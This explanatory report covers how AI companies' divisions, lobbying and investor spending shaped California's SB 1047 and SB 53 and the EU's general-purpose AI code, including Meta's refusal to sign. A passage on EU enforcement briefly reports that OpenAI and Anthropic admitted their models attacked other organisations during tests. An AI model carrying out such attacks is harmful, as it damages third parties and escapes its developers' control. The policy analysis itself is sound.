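# How AI developers' splits and political money shaped the frontier AI laws of 2025

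## What the frontier AI laws require, and the 2024 veto behind them

Frontier AI laws place duties on the few companies that develop the largest general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They deal mainly with rare disasters that kill many people or destroy property on a huge scale, and leave most everyday complaints about AI to other statutes. California, New York and the European Union adopted the first rules of this kind in 2025, some binding and some only partly so. The companies were divided over them. Anthropic endorsed California's law, SB 53, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with other regimes in place of its own rules, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code. Investors paid for a campaign against a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

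California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Much of what SB 53 requires and omits stems from that veto.

### What a transparency law asks

According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

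A transparency law requires developers to publish and follow their own safety policies and to report incidents, but it doesn't set technical standards. The main policy is the safety framework, in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. This includes how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer must not lie about the framework, but the framework can be lax as long as it covers the topics listed in the statute and the developer follows it.

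Legislators have stronger tools than transparency laws. Liability makes a developer pay damages if its carelessness contributed to a disaster, and the threat of this is supposed to make it careful beforehand. Mandatory testing makes a developer look for dangerous capabilities before release, whether or not it thinks the search is worthwhile. Licensing bars anyone from training or releasing a large model without the state's permission. A transparency law relies on publicity and on penalties for developers that break their commitments, but it can also support the other tools, because a plaintiff can cite a developer's published framework against it.

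### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the operations threshold was about ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence.

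The June version required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would pose no unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could enable such harm and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would also review yearly certifications. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. Cloud companies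 had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

The bill vetoed in 2024 would have made testing mandatory, backed by liability. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate from a state-accredited outside auditor before release. This would have been fairly close to licensing, although the committee's staff insisted, correctly in the strict sense, that the bill did not create a state licensing regime.

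### The opposition

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, and industry opposition hardened over the summer. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and more than 130 founders signed a letter from the startup incubator Y Combinator claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

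Meta, which gives away the weights of its Llama models, had a more specific objection. It feared that developers would stop releasing weights if they were held responsible for what other people did with their code. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The committee's June amendments partly addressed the open-source objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

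On 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a long legal critique of the bill. Some of its claims contradict the bill's text. The firm called the $100 million threshold largely meaningless because many startups had raised more than that, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not a company's funds. It also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the June text put the duties on whoever first trained the model or retrained it with a very large amount of additional computing. The firm's objection about perjury was stronger. Company officers would have had to certify, under criminal penalty, how large various hypothetical harms might be, and nobody knows how to measure that with confidence.

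OpenAI (2024) came out against the bill on 21 August. It argued that weapons and national security were matters for the federal government, that a patchwork of state laws would slow the country down, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported. His reply was mostly fair, since OpenAI mentioned the protocols and the bill's supervisory board only to argue that federal agencies should handle such things. Wiener had already reminded Y Combinator's founders that technology companies also predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, and that it had not happened.

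On 15 August, members of Congress from Newsom's own party also wrote to him opposing the bill. OpenAI noted in its letter that they had taken "the rare step" of encouraging a veto. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's Speaker that recent amendments had improved the bill but that its underlying structure still had substantial problems.

The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the nonprofits that sponsored it and, eventually, Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI. Critics pointed to the nonprofits' funders. The Center for AI Safety had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the effective altruism movement, and Fortune (2024) reported that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, dismissed all the bill's supporters on that ground.

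### How Anthropic moved

Anthropic took neither side at first. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would "support if amended". The company wanted the state to require developers to have a safety framework but to have no say over its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act on little more than a missing framework, false statements or an imminent catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider whether the developer's framework had been good enough, and a developer with a poor one would share the liability. Anthropic called this approach deterrence and argued that safety practices were too new for officials to turn into rules.

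The position is also convenient for a company that already had such a framework and would prefer to keep writing it alone. Some of Anthropic's requests had little to do with immature science, such as removing the bill's protections for whistleblowers at contractors and its rules on uniform pricing.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, writing for one of the sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. His list can be compared with the July requests.

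| Anthropic's request, 23 July | The bill after 15 August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Gone, but its three main duties moved to an existing agency, and the board above it grew from five members to nine |
| Confine enforcement before harm to a few cases | Civil penalties only for harm or imminent danger; the Attorney General could still seek injunctions earlier |
| Weigh the quality of the framework in judging "reasonable care" | Yes |
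| Remove perjury | Yes |
| Remove uniform pricing | Yes |
| Treat a retrained model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost | A $10 million threshold |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report incidents | No |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No, though their employers' duties became lighter |

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. But Anthropic was not solely responsible for the changes, since Y Combinator's founders and Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury clause, and Wiener had told a Y Combinator audience in July that he was open to dropping the Division. The $10 million figure and the clause on the quality of the framework are closer to Anthropic's letter than to anything in the other companies' objections.

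On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain, and set out the arguments on both sides. Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill, though its supporters have often counted the letter as an endorsement. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill, describes Anthropic as dithering and then supporting it.

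In the letter, Amodei warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. He argued that the law also needed stronger incentives, such as liability. A year later, his company endorsed SB 53, which relies chiefly on transparency.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. Ghaffary (2024) reported an Assembly count of 41 to 9 on the evening of the Assembly vote. The final tallies were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the copy of Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. More senators voted against the weaker bill than had voted against the stronger one in May. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, and the bill's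 48 Assembly votes were six short of that.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message objected that it singled out models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security" (Newsom, 2024). The bill also ignored where a system was used, he argued, and would apply stringent standards to a large model even for trivial tasks, whether or not it handled sensitive data or critical decisions. He wrote that any such law had to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

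Newsom's veto message left out several of the opponents' arguments and rejected one outright. He wrote "I disagree" in response to OpenAI's main argument, that California had no role in the national security side of AI. He also allowed that a California-only approach might well be warranted while Congress did nothing. Startups had feared that the bill would apply to them, but Newsom objected that it left out smaller models.

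The size threshold may not have been the main reason for the veto. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, uses the same figure of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test that narrows the law further. His remarks before the veto sound more like the industry's worries. In May 2024 he warned legislators not to over-regulate or "chase a shiny object", and in September he said that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to MarTech's *Newsom vetoes pioneering AI safety legislation*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that observers attributed the veto to lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and to opposition from California's members of Congress. None of this proves that his stated reasons were a pretence. He may have minded the threshold less in SB 53 because a badly drawn threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light.

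### The Working Group

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The experts became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would design their own safety practices and the state would check them by requiring disclosure, protecting employees who speak up, collecting incident reports and encouraging outside evaluation.

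The group settled in advance what the governor could politically accept. He had asked for a law grounded in evidence and had chosen the people who would judge what the evidence supported. Wiener then wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. The bill follows the incremental strategy of passing modest rules first and strengthening them later, rather than seeking strict controls at once.

### How a company can shape a bill

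The most orderly way for a company to tell legislators whether it supports or opposes a bill is to register a position. It can also register as "oppose unless amended" or "support if amended" and state the changes it wants. Committee staff read these filings and sometimes act on them, though not always as the sender hoped. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce complained that one exemption in SB 1047 put developers in a "catch-22", because they had to certify a model as harmless before it existed. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it, which left every developer of a covered model subject to the bill's full duties.

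Companies also write to the governor, who can veto a bill alone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on 22 August, before the Assembly had voted. Trade associations let a company fight a bill without signing anything itself, and they can use cruder arguments. After the August amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair SB 1047.

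A threat of litigation influences a bill's author more than those who vote on it. Andreessen Horowitz warned Wiener that SB 1047 violated the US Constitution by burdening interstate commerce and would get stuck in court. An author who believes such a warning may trim the bill to protect it from a lawsuit.

AI companies and their investors also spent money on lobbying and political campaigns. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, KQED reported. Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September of that year, its highest quarterly figure in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). On 13 September it gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. In 2025, investors put money into Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs operate on a larger scale.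 They are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

The millions Google spent are a poor explanation for the veto. Its disclosure covered more than 30 bills without breaking down the spending by bill, and Wiener thought the company cared more about a bill to fund journalism, as LAist reported. The legislators who received the September cheques had already voted on SB 1047.

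Successive drafts of a bill give better evidence of influence. If a company asks for a specific change on a known date and the next draft includes it, with the same figure or wording, the company probably influenced the bill, especially if nobody else asked for the change. The dates of companies' positions can help distinguish a company that won a change from one that only welcomed it. Statements by the decision-makers, such as Wiener's about Anthropic or Newsom's veto message, are the most direct evidence, but politicians have their own reasons for naming one motive and omitting another.

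### Three explanations to test

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it governs, for example by burdening their smaller rivals. Andreessen Horowitz made this argument against SB 1047, saying that large companies, unlike startups, have "armies of lawyers". If capture explains a law, the largest developers should favour it and its costs should fall on smaller ones. OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed SB 1047, which counts against that explanation.

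Another explanation is "Bootleggers and Baptists", a name the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. Baptists wanted Sunday liquor sales banned on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it brought them customers. In AI, the Baptists would be the safety nonprofits, and the bootlegger would be a developer that expects a rule to cost its rivals more than itself. Anthropic is the obvious candidate because it already had a safety framework when other developers had vague ones or none. Its interest would show in the text it asked for as well as in its endorsement.

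A veto player is someone whose consent a law needs. On this account, a law can only be as strong as its most reluctant veto player will accept, and lobbying matters mostly through its effect on that person. Wiener's August amendments won over Anthropic but not Newsom, whose signature the bill needed.

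## The EU code for general-purpose AI and Meta's refusal to sign

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages over several years. Since 2 August 2025 it has bound every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The Commission, the EU's executive, published the code of practice three weeks before that date as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Meta's refusal to sign therefore did not change its legal obligations.

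The EU's AI Act was already law by July 2025, which limited what a developer's opposition could achieve. Meta could not hope for a veto like Governor Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047. Developers could still influence the people who turned the Act's general duties into detailed measures, and they had some leverage because a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers don't sign it.

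### How the code depends on the Act

Article 53 of the Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the risk that the most capable models could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53.

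The two articles give little detail on how to comply, so the code provides it. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, then confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises companies that sign a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

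A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 of the Act requires "alternative adequate means of compliance" (quoted from the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk), and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. In guidelines of 18 July 2025, the Commission suggested that companies that don't sign compare their own measures with those in the code. They are likely to use the code anyway, but without a method that the Commission has approved in advance.

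### The three chapters

The transparency chapter consists mainly of a form on which a provider documents its model. The copyright chapter commits signatories to crawl only content they can lawfully access, to obey the files that websites use to exclude crawlers, and to take steps against outputs that infringe copyright. Both chapters are open to every provider.

The safety and security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. A signatory must first write a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The framework must set out risk tiers, criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards each tier requires. It must also include an estimate of when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting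 a model on the EU market.

During development, a signatory to the code runs light evaluations at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of computing. It fully assesses the model before release. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and reassesses the model, and it may not proceed until the risk is acceptable.

The chapter requires more than a transparency law such as SB 53 does. Signatories promise to keep up with the state of the art and must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk resembles the one in SB 1047, but here the developer decides which risks are unacceptable. The public gets less information than in California, because the full framework goes to the AI Office and signatories have to publish a summary at most.

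The experts who led work on this chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" but also published a list of concerns. They had written it for an estimated 5 to 15 companies, but expected the 10^25 threshold to cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission changed it. They wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and a reporting channel for whistleblowers, whom existing law did not fully protect.

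### Lobbying over the drafts

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May for the final version. Around a thousand people and organisations could comment. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs while most other participants had only large plenary meetings.

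The list of risks changed most visibly between drafts. The December draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The March draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider. Four risks remain on the compulsory list in the final code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law that legislators had already agreed.

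Developers benefited from the change, but lobbying is not the only plausible explanation. The chairs read the Act's definition of systemic risk as covering dangers specific to the most advanced models, and less advanced models can discriminate too. The legal argument and the industry's preference both favored the change, and the drafts alone can't show which mattered more.

Companies complained that the code went too far. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in February 2025 that Meta would not sign the draft as it stood. According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, large technology companies and the heads of European firms criticised the drafting and wanted more time to comply.

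### Who signed

The main developers announced their decisions within about three weeks of publication.

| Developer | Decision | Reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Said on 11 July that it would sign | Saw a workable way to meet EU rules and grow in Europe |
| Meta | Refused on 18 July | Legal uncertainty, and measures beyond the scope of the Act |
| Microsoft | Called signing likely on 18 July, and was on the list of 1 August | Welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry |
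| Anthropic | Said on 21 July that it would sign | Said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | Said on 30 July that it would sign | Hoped for better access to AI tools in Europe, but feared slower development and exposure of trade secrets |
| xAI | Said on 31 July that it would sign the safety and security chapter only | Supported AI safety, but considered the other parts harmful |
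| Mistral | Was on the list of 1 August | Had asked for a delay to the Act a few weeks earlier |

The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports OpenAI's reason, and Outlook Business (2025) gives the date of xAI's announcement. xAI's signature doesn't exempt it from the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, so it must show by other means that it complies.

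The first list of signatories had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A copy of the Commission's list from September 2026 has 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it.

Anthropic said it signed on principle, but signing also suited it. The company had kept a safety framework since 2023, so complying with the code's most demanding chapter meant extending work it was already doing. The same was broadly true of OpenAI and Google, and also of Meta, which had published its own framework in February 2025. A lack of preparation is therefore a poor explanation for Meta's refusal.

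Developers also had practical reasons to sign. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Most of the large American developers still signed.

### The request for a two-year delay

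In early July 2025 several dozen European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission declined. Mistral then signed the code, which, without a pause, was the easiest way to comply with rules that were about to take effect.

Kaplan drew on the companies' request in his statement, writing that Meta shared their concern that "over-reach" would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". This gave an American company's refusal some European backing. But the request was about the timetable of the whole Act, including its rules for AI in hiring, credit and medical devices, so it offers little support for the claim that this code was badly drafted.

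### Meta's two arguments

Kaplan claimed that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not cite a specific clause, so testing his claims means checking them against the whole text.

Meta could find some support for its first claim in the code. The code requires a framework to stay "state-of-the-art", a standard that rises as other companies improve their practices. Signatories also agree to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, and in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office, including guidance it had yet to write. The chairs also wanted the Commission to be able to make emergency updates that took effect immediately, in rare cases. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* noted that the code left several questions unanswered, such as the criteria for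 reporting serious incidents.

Yet the firm also observed that these gaps gave providers some leeway. More importantly, Meta did not escape the uncertainty by refusing, because it still had to satisfy Article 55, which is vaguer than the code, and persuade the Commission that its alternative was adequate. Meta's argument makes more sense as a worry about commitments, since a company that signs makes a long list of specific promises that the AI Office can check one by one. A company with enough lawyers may rationally prefer to argue over a short statute, though that isn't quite the reason Kaplan gave.

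The charge of overreach is better founded, because the code asks for measures that Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act don't mention. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law, and the code adds safeguards against infringing outputs. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the code adds forecasts of future risk tiers and measures to promote a "healthy risk culture".

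Meta's claim that the code goes "far beyond" the AI Act is an exaggeration for the safety chapter and arguable for the copyright chapter. A code is meant to spell out what general duties involve, and a company can hardly assess the risks of its next model without some idea of the point at which it would become dangerous. The parliamentarians who complained about the March draft thought the experts who wrote it had done less than the Act required. If copyright was Meta's main difficulty, it could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did two weeks later.

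### Meta's interest in open weights

Unlike most of its rivals, Meta had a commercial reason to be wary of the code. The code requires signatories to monitor a model after release and to keep reducing its risks throughout its life. That is harder for a model anyone can download, such as Llama, because its developer can't withdraw every copy or restore safeguards that users remove. Meta had raised a similar objection to SB 1047.

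Article 53 of the Act exempts open models from some documentation requirements, but not if they are classed as posing systemic risk. By Meta's own figures, its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk whatever the licence. The duties hardest to reconcile with open weights come from Article 55 of the Act, so Meta could not avoid them by refusing to sign the code.

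Open weights may have made the code less attractive to Meta, but they didn't rule out signing it. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, and it signed all three chapters.

Meta's practice has since weakened this explanation. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, and claimed parity with ChatGPT and Claude without publishing benchmarks, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin treated the choice between open and closed weights as decisive for Meta's obligations under the Act. This is probably too strong for a frontier model, since the Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

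Meta has since kept Muse Wonder proprietary and opened a separate model, Muse Spark Open, as TechCentral.ie reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Meta's flagship is now closed, much like those of the companies that signed the code.

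### What the refusal changed

Meta's refusal did not change the code, which the experts had finished eight days earlier. The Commission confirmed the text as an official compliance tool two weeks after the refusal. Meta's threat in February 2025 may have had more effect. It came while the code could still change, as Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 had for that bill, and it may have encouraged the drafters to soften the text. No other large Western developer refused the whole code.

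The consequences for Meta were modest. It gave up the promise of lighter scrutiny and its claim to a place in the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office and signatories work to apply the code consistently. It also could not cite a signature in debates over rules elsewhere, as OpenAI soon did when it asked California for an exemption.

Meta also had time before it faced enforcement. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The 2027 deadline covers the Llama models Meta had released before August 2025. The duties applied to new models at once, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, so a company that doubted the code could refuse to sign and see how the regulator behaved.

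### Enforcement from August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a company to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Meta, whose 2024 revenue was about $164 billion, the maximum would be nearly $5 billion.

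According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office intends to begin with technical discussions with companies rather than fines, and to use its formal powers only if those discussions aren't enough.

European industry later obtained much of the delay that the Commission had refused it in 2025. In November 2025, four months after that refusal, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

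The official justification for the postponement was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Lobbying may have helped, but the missing standards were a real problem for thousands of ordinary businesses. Meta and the other model developers got no comparable postponement. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, as did the Commission's powers to enforce them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* made the same point about those powers while the package was still being negotiated.

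The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this can't be right, because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August.

Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented "humans or AI" from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked about outside evaluators' access to models and monitoring after release. A separate set of requests concerned copyright and training data.

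Some companies received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about ten companies had received questions on safety and about twenty on copyright, and confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. OpenAI and Anthropic received questions even though both had signed the code.

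OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests, also drew the most visible follow-up. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked them how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Virkkunen suggested that developers' talk of human extinction might be marketing, and said that a company which considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

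It is not publicly known whether Meta received one of the August requests. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked. Meta's known disputes with the Commission in 2026 arose under other laws. In June the Commission ordered it under competition law to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. On 2 December the Commission asked Meta, Google and Apple about "nudification" apps under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

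The AI Office's use of the code may have a more lasting effect on Meta. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, concluded from the August requests that the Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Office is using the voluntary code as the standard for all providers, including Meta, which refused to sign it.

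It is less certain how strictly the Office can apply that standard. According to Lawfare, the Swiss think tank Pour Demain found in a report that the Office's projected staff and budget were inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the heaviest duties still depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the means to check them. Their argument applies both to Meta's alternative measures and to the signatories' promises.

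## California's SB 53: what was cut, and what Anthropic's endorsement did

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Before it passed, developers could narrow or defeat SB 53, whereas in Europe they had argued over how to carry out an existing law.

Legislators added to SB 53 until July and began cutting it in late August. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, three days after the last change to its text.

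### The bill that passed the Senate 37 to 0

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, five months before the governor's Working Group finished its report. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the spring version had two parts. The first protected employees of developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model. They could tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues that their employer's work posed a "critical risk", or that the employer had misled people about such risks. A critical risk was one of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

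The second part created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and startups. The consortium would begin work only if the legislature funded it.

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53 together with the Secure AI Project. Their interests differed somewhat. At the September hearing, Economic Security California Action's director, Teri Olle, used her two minutes to talk about CalCompute, contrasting Stanford's roughly 300 specialised chips with Microsoft's 1.8 million, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener said at the same hearing that more than one college campus wanted to host the CalCompute cluster. Unions and the University of California supported the bill alongside the AI safety groups.

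The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to SB 53, and the full Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May. That vote is weak evidence of a consensus on regulating AI developers, because the bill did not yet require anyone to publish a safety framework or report an incident. When it returned to the Senate in September with those requirements, eight senators voted against it.

### What July added

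The Working Group reported on 17 June. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. On 8 July Wiener added several of the group's recommendations to the bill. The amended bill would require any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a "safety and security protocol", issue a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days.

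The Assembly's privacy committee heard the new version on 16 July and negotiated further amendments with Wiener. Most made the bill stricter, as the staff analysis shows (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025)). Developers would have to publish the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, and report the first time a model crossed one. They would have to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatened lives. They would also have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, although SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require that ability.

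The committee also added annual independent audits, starting in 2030. Each large developer would have to hire an outside auditor to judge whether it had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine compliance. The auditor would have access to the relevant internal material and would send a summary to the Attorney General.

The staff compared a system without audits to letting students grade their own exams. They accepted that few firms could yet do audits, so they allowed more than four years for a market to develop. The Working Group had also called outside assessment essential, arguing that developers alone couldn't fully understand their technology's risks.

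Another July amendment exempted developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less. The staff noted that Anthropic had recently used this figure when describing its proposed transparency rules. The exemption, which stayed in the bill for about six weeks, is the clearest sign of Anthropic's influence on the text of SB 53.

### What the legislature took out

The bill shrank in two rounds of amendments, both recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it on 29 August with amendments, which were printed on 2 September. Wiener amended it again on the Assembly floor on 5 September, so extensively that it had to go back to the privacy committee.

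The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 11 September analysis lists the changes made since July "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't separate the two rounds of changes. The table compares the version the committee approved in July with the one Newsom signed.

| Provision | July version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
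| Highest civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors | Protected as whistleblowers | Not protected |
| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models, with exclusions it had to explain | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Changing who is covered | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Summaries sent confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services |
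| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| False statements about risk | Banned | Banned unless reasonable and made in good faith |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Not addressed | Overridden |

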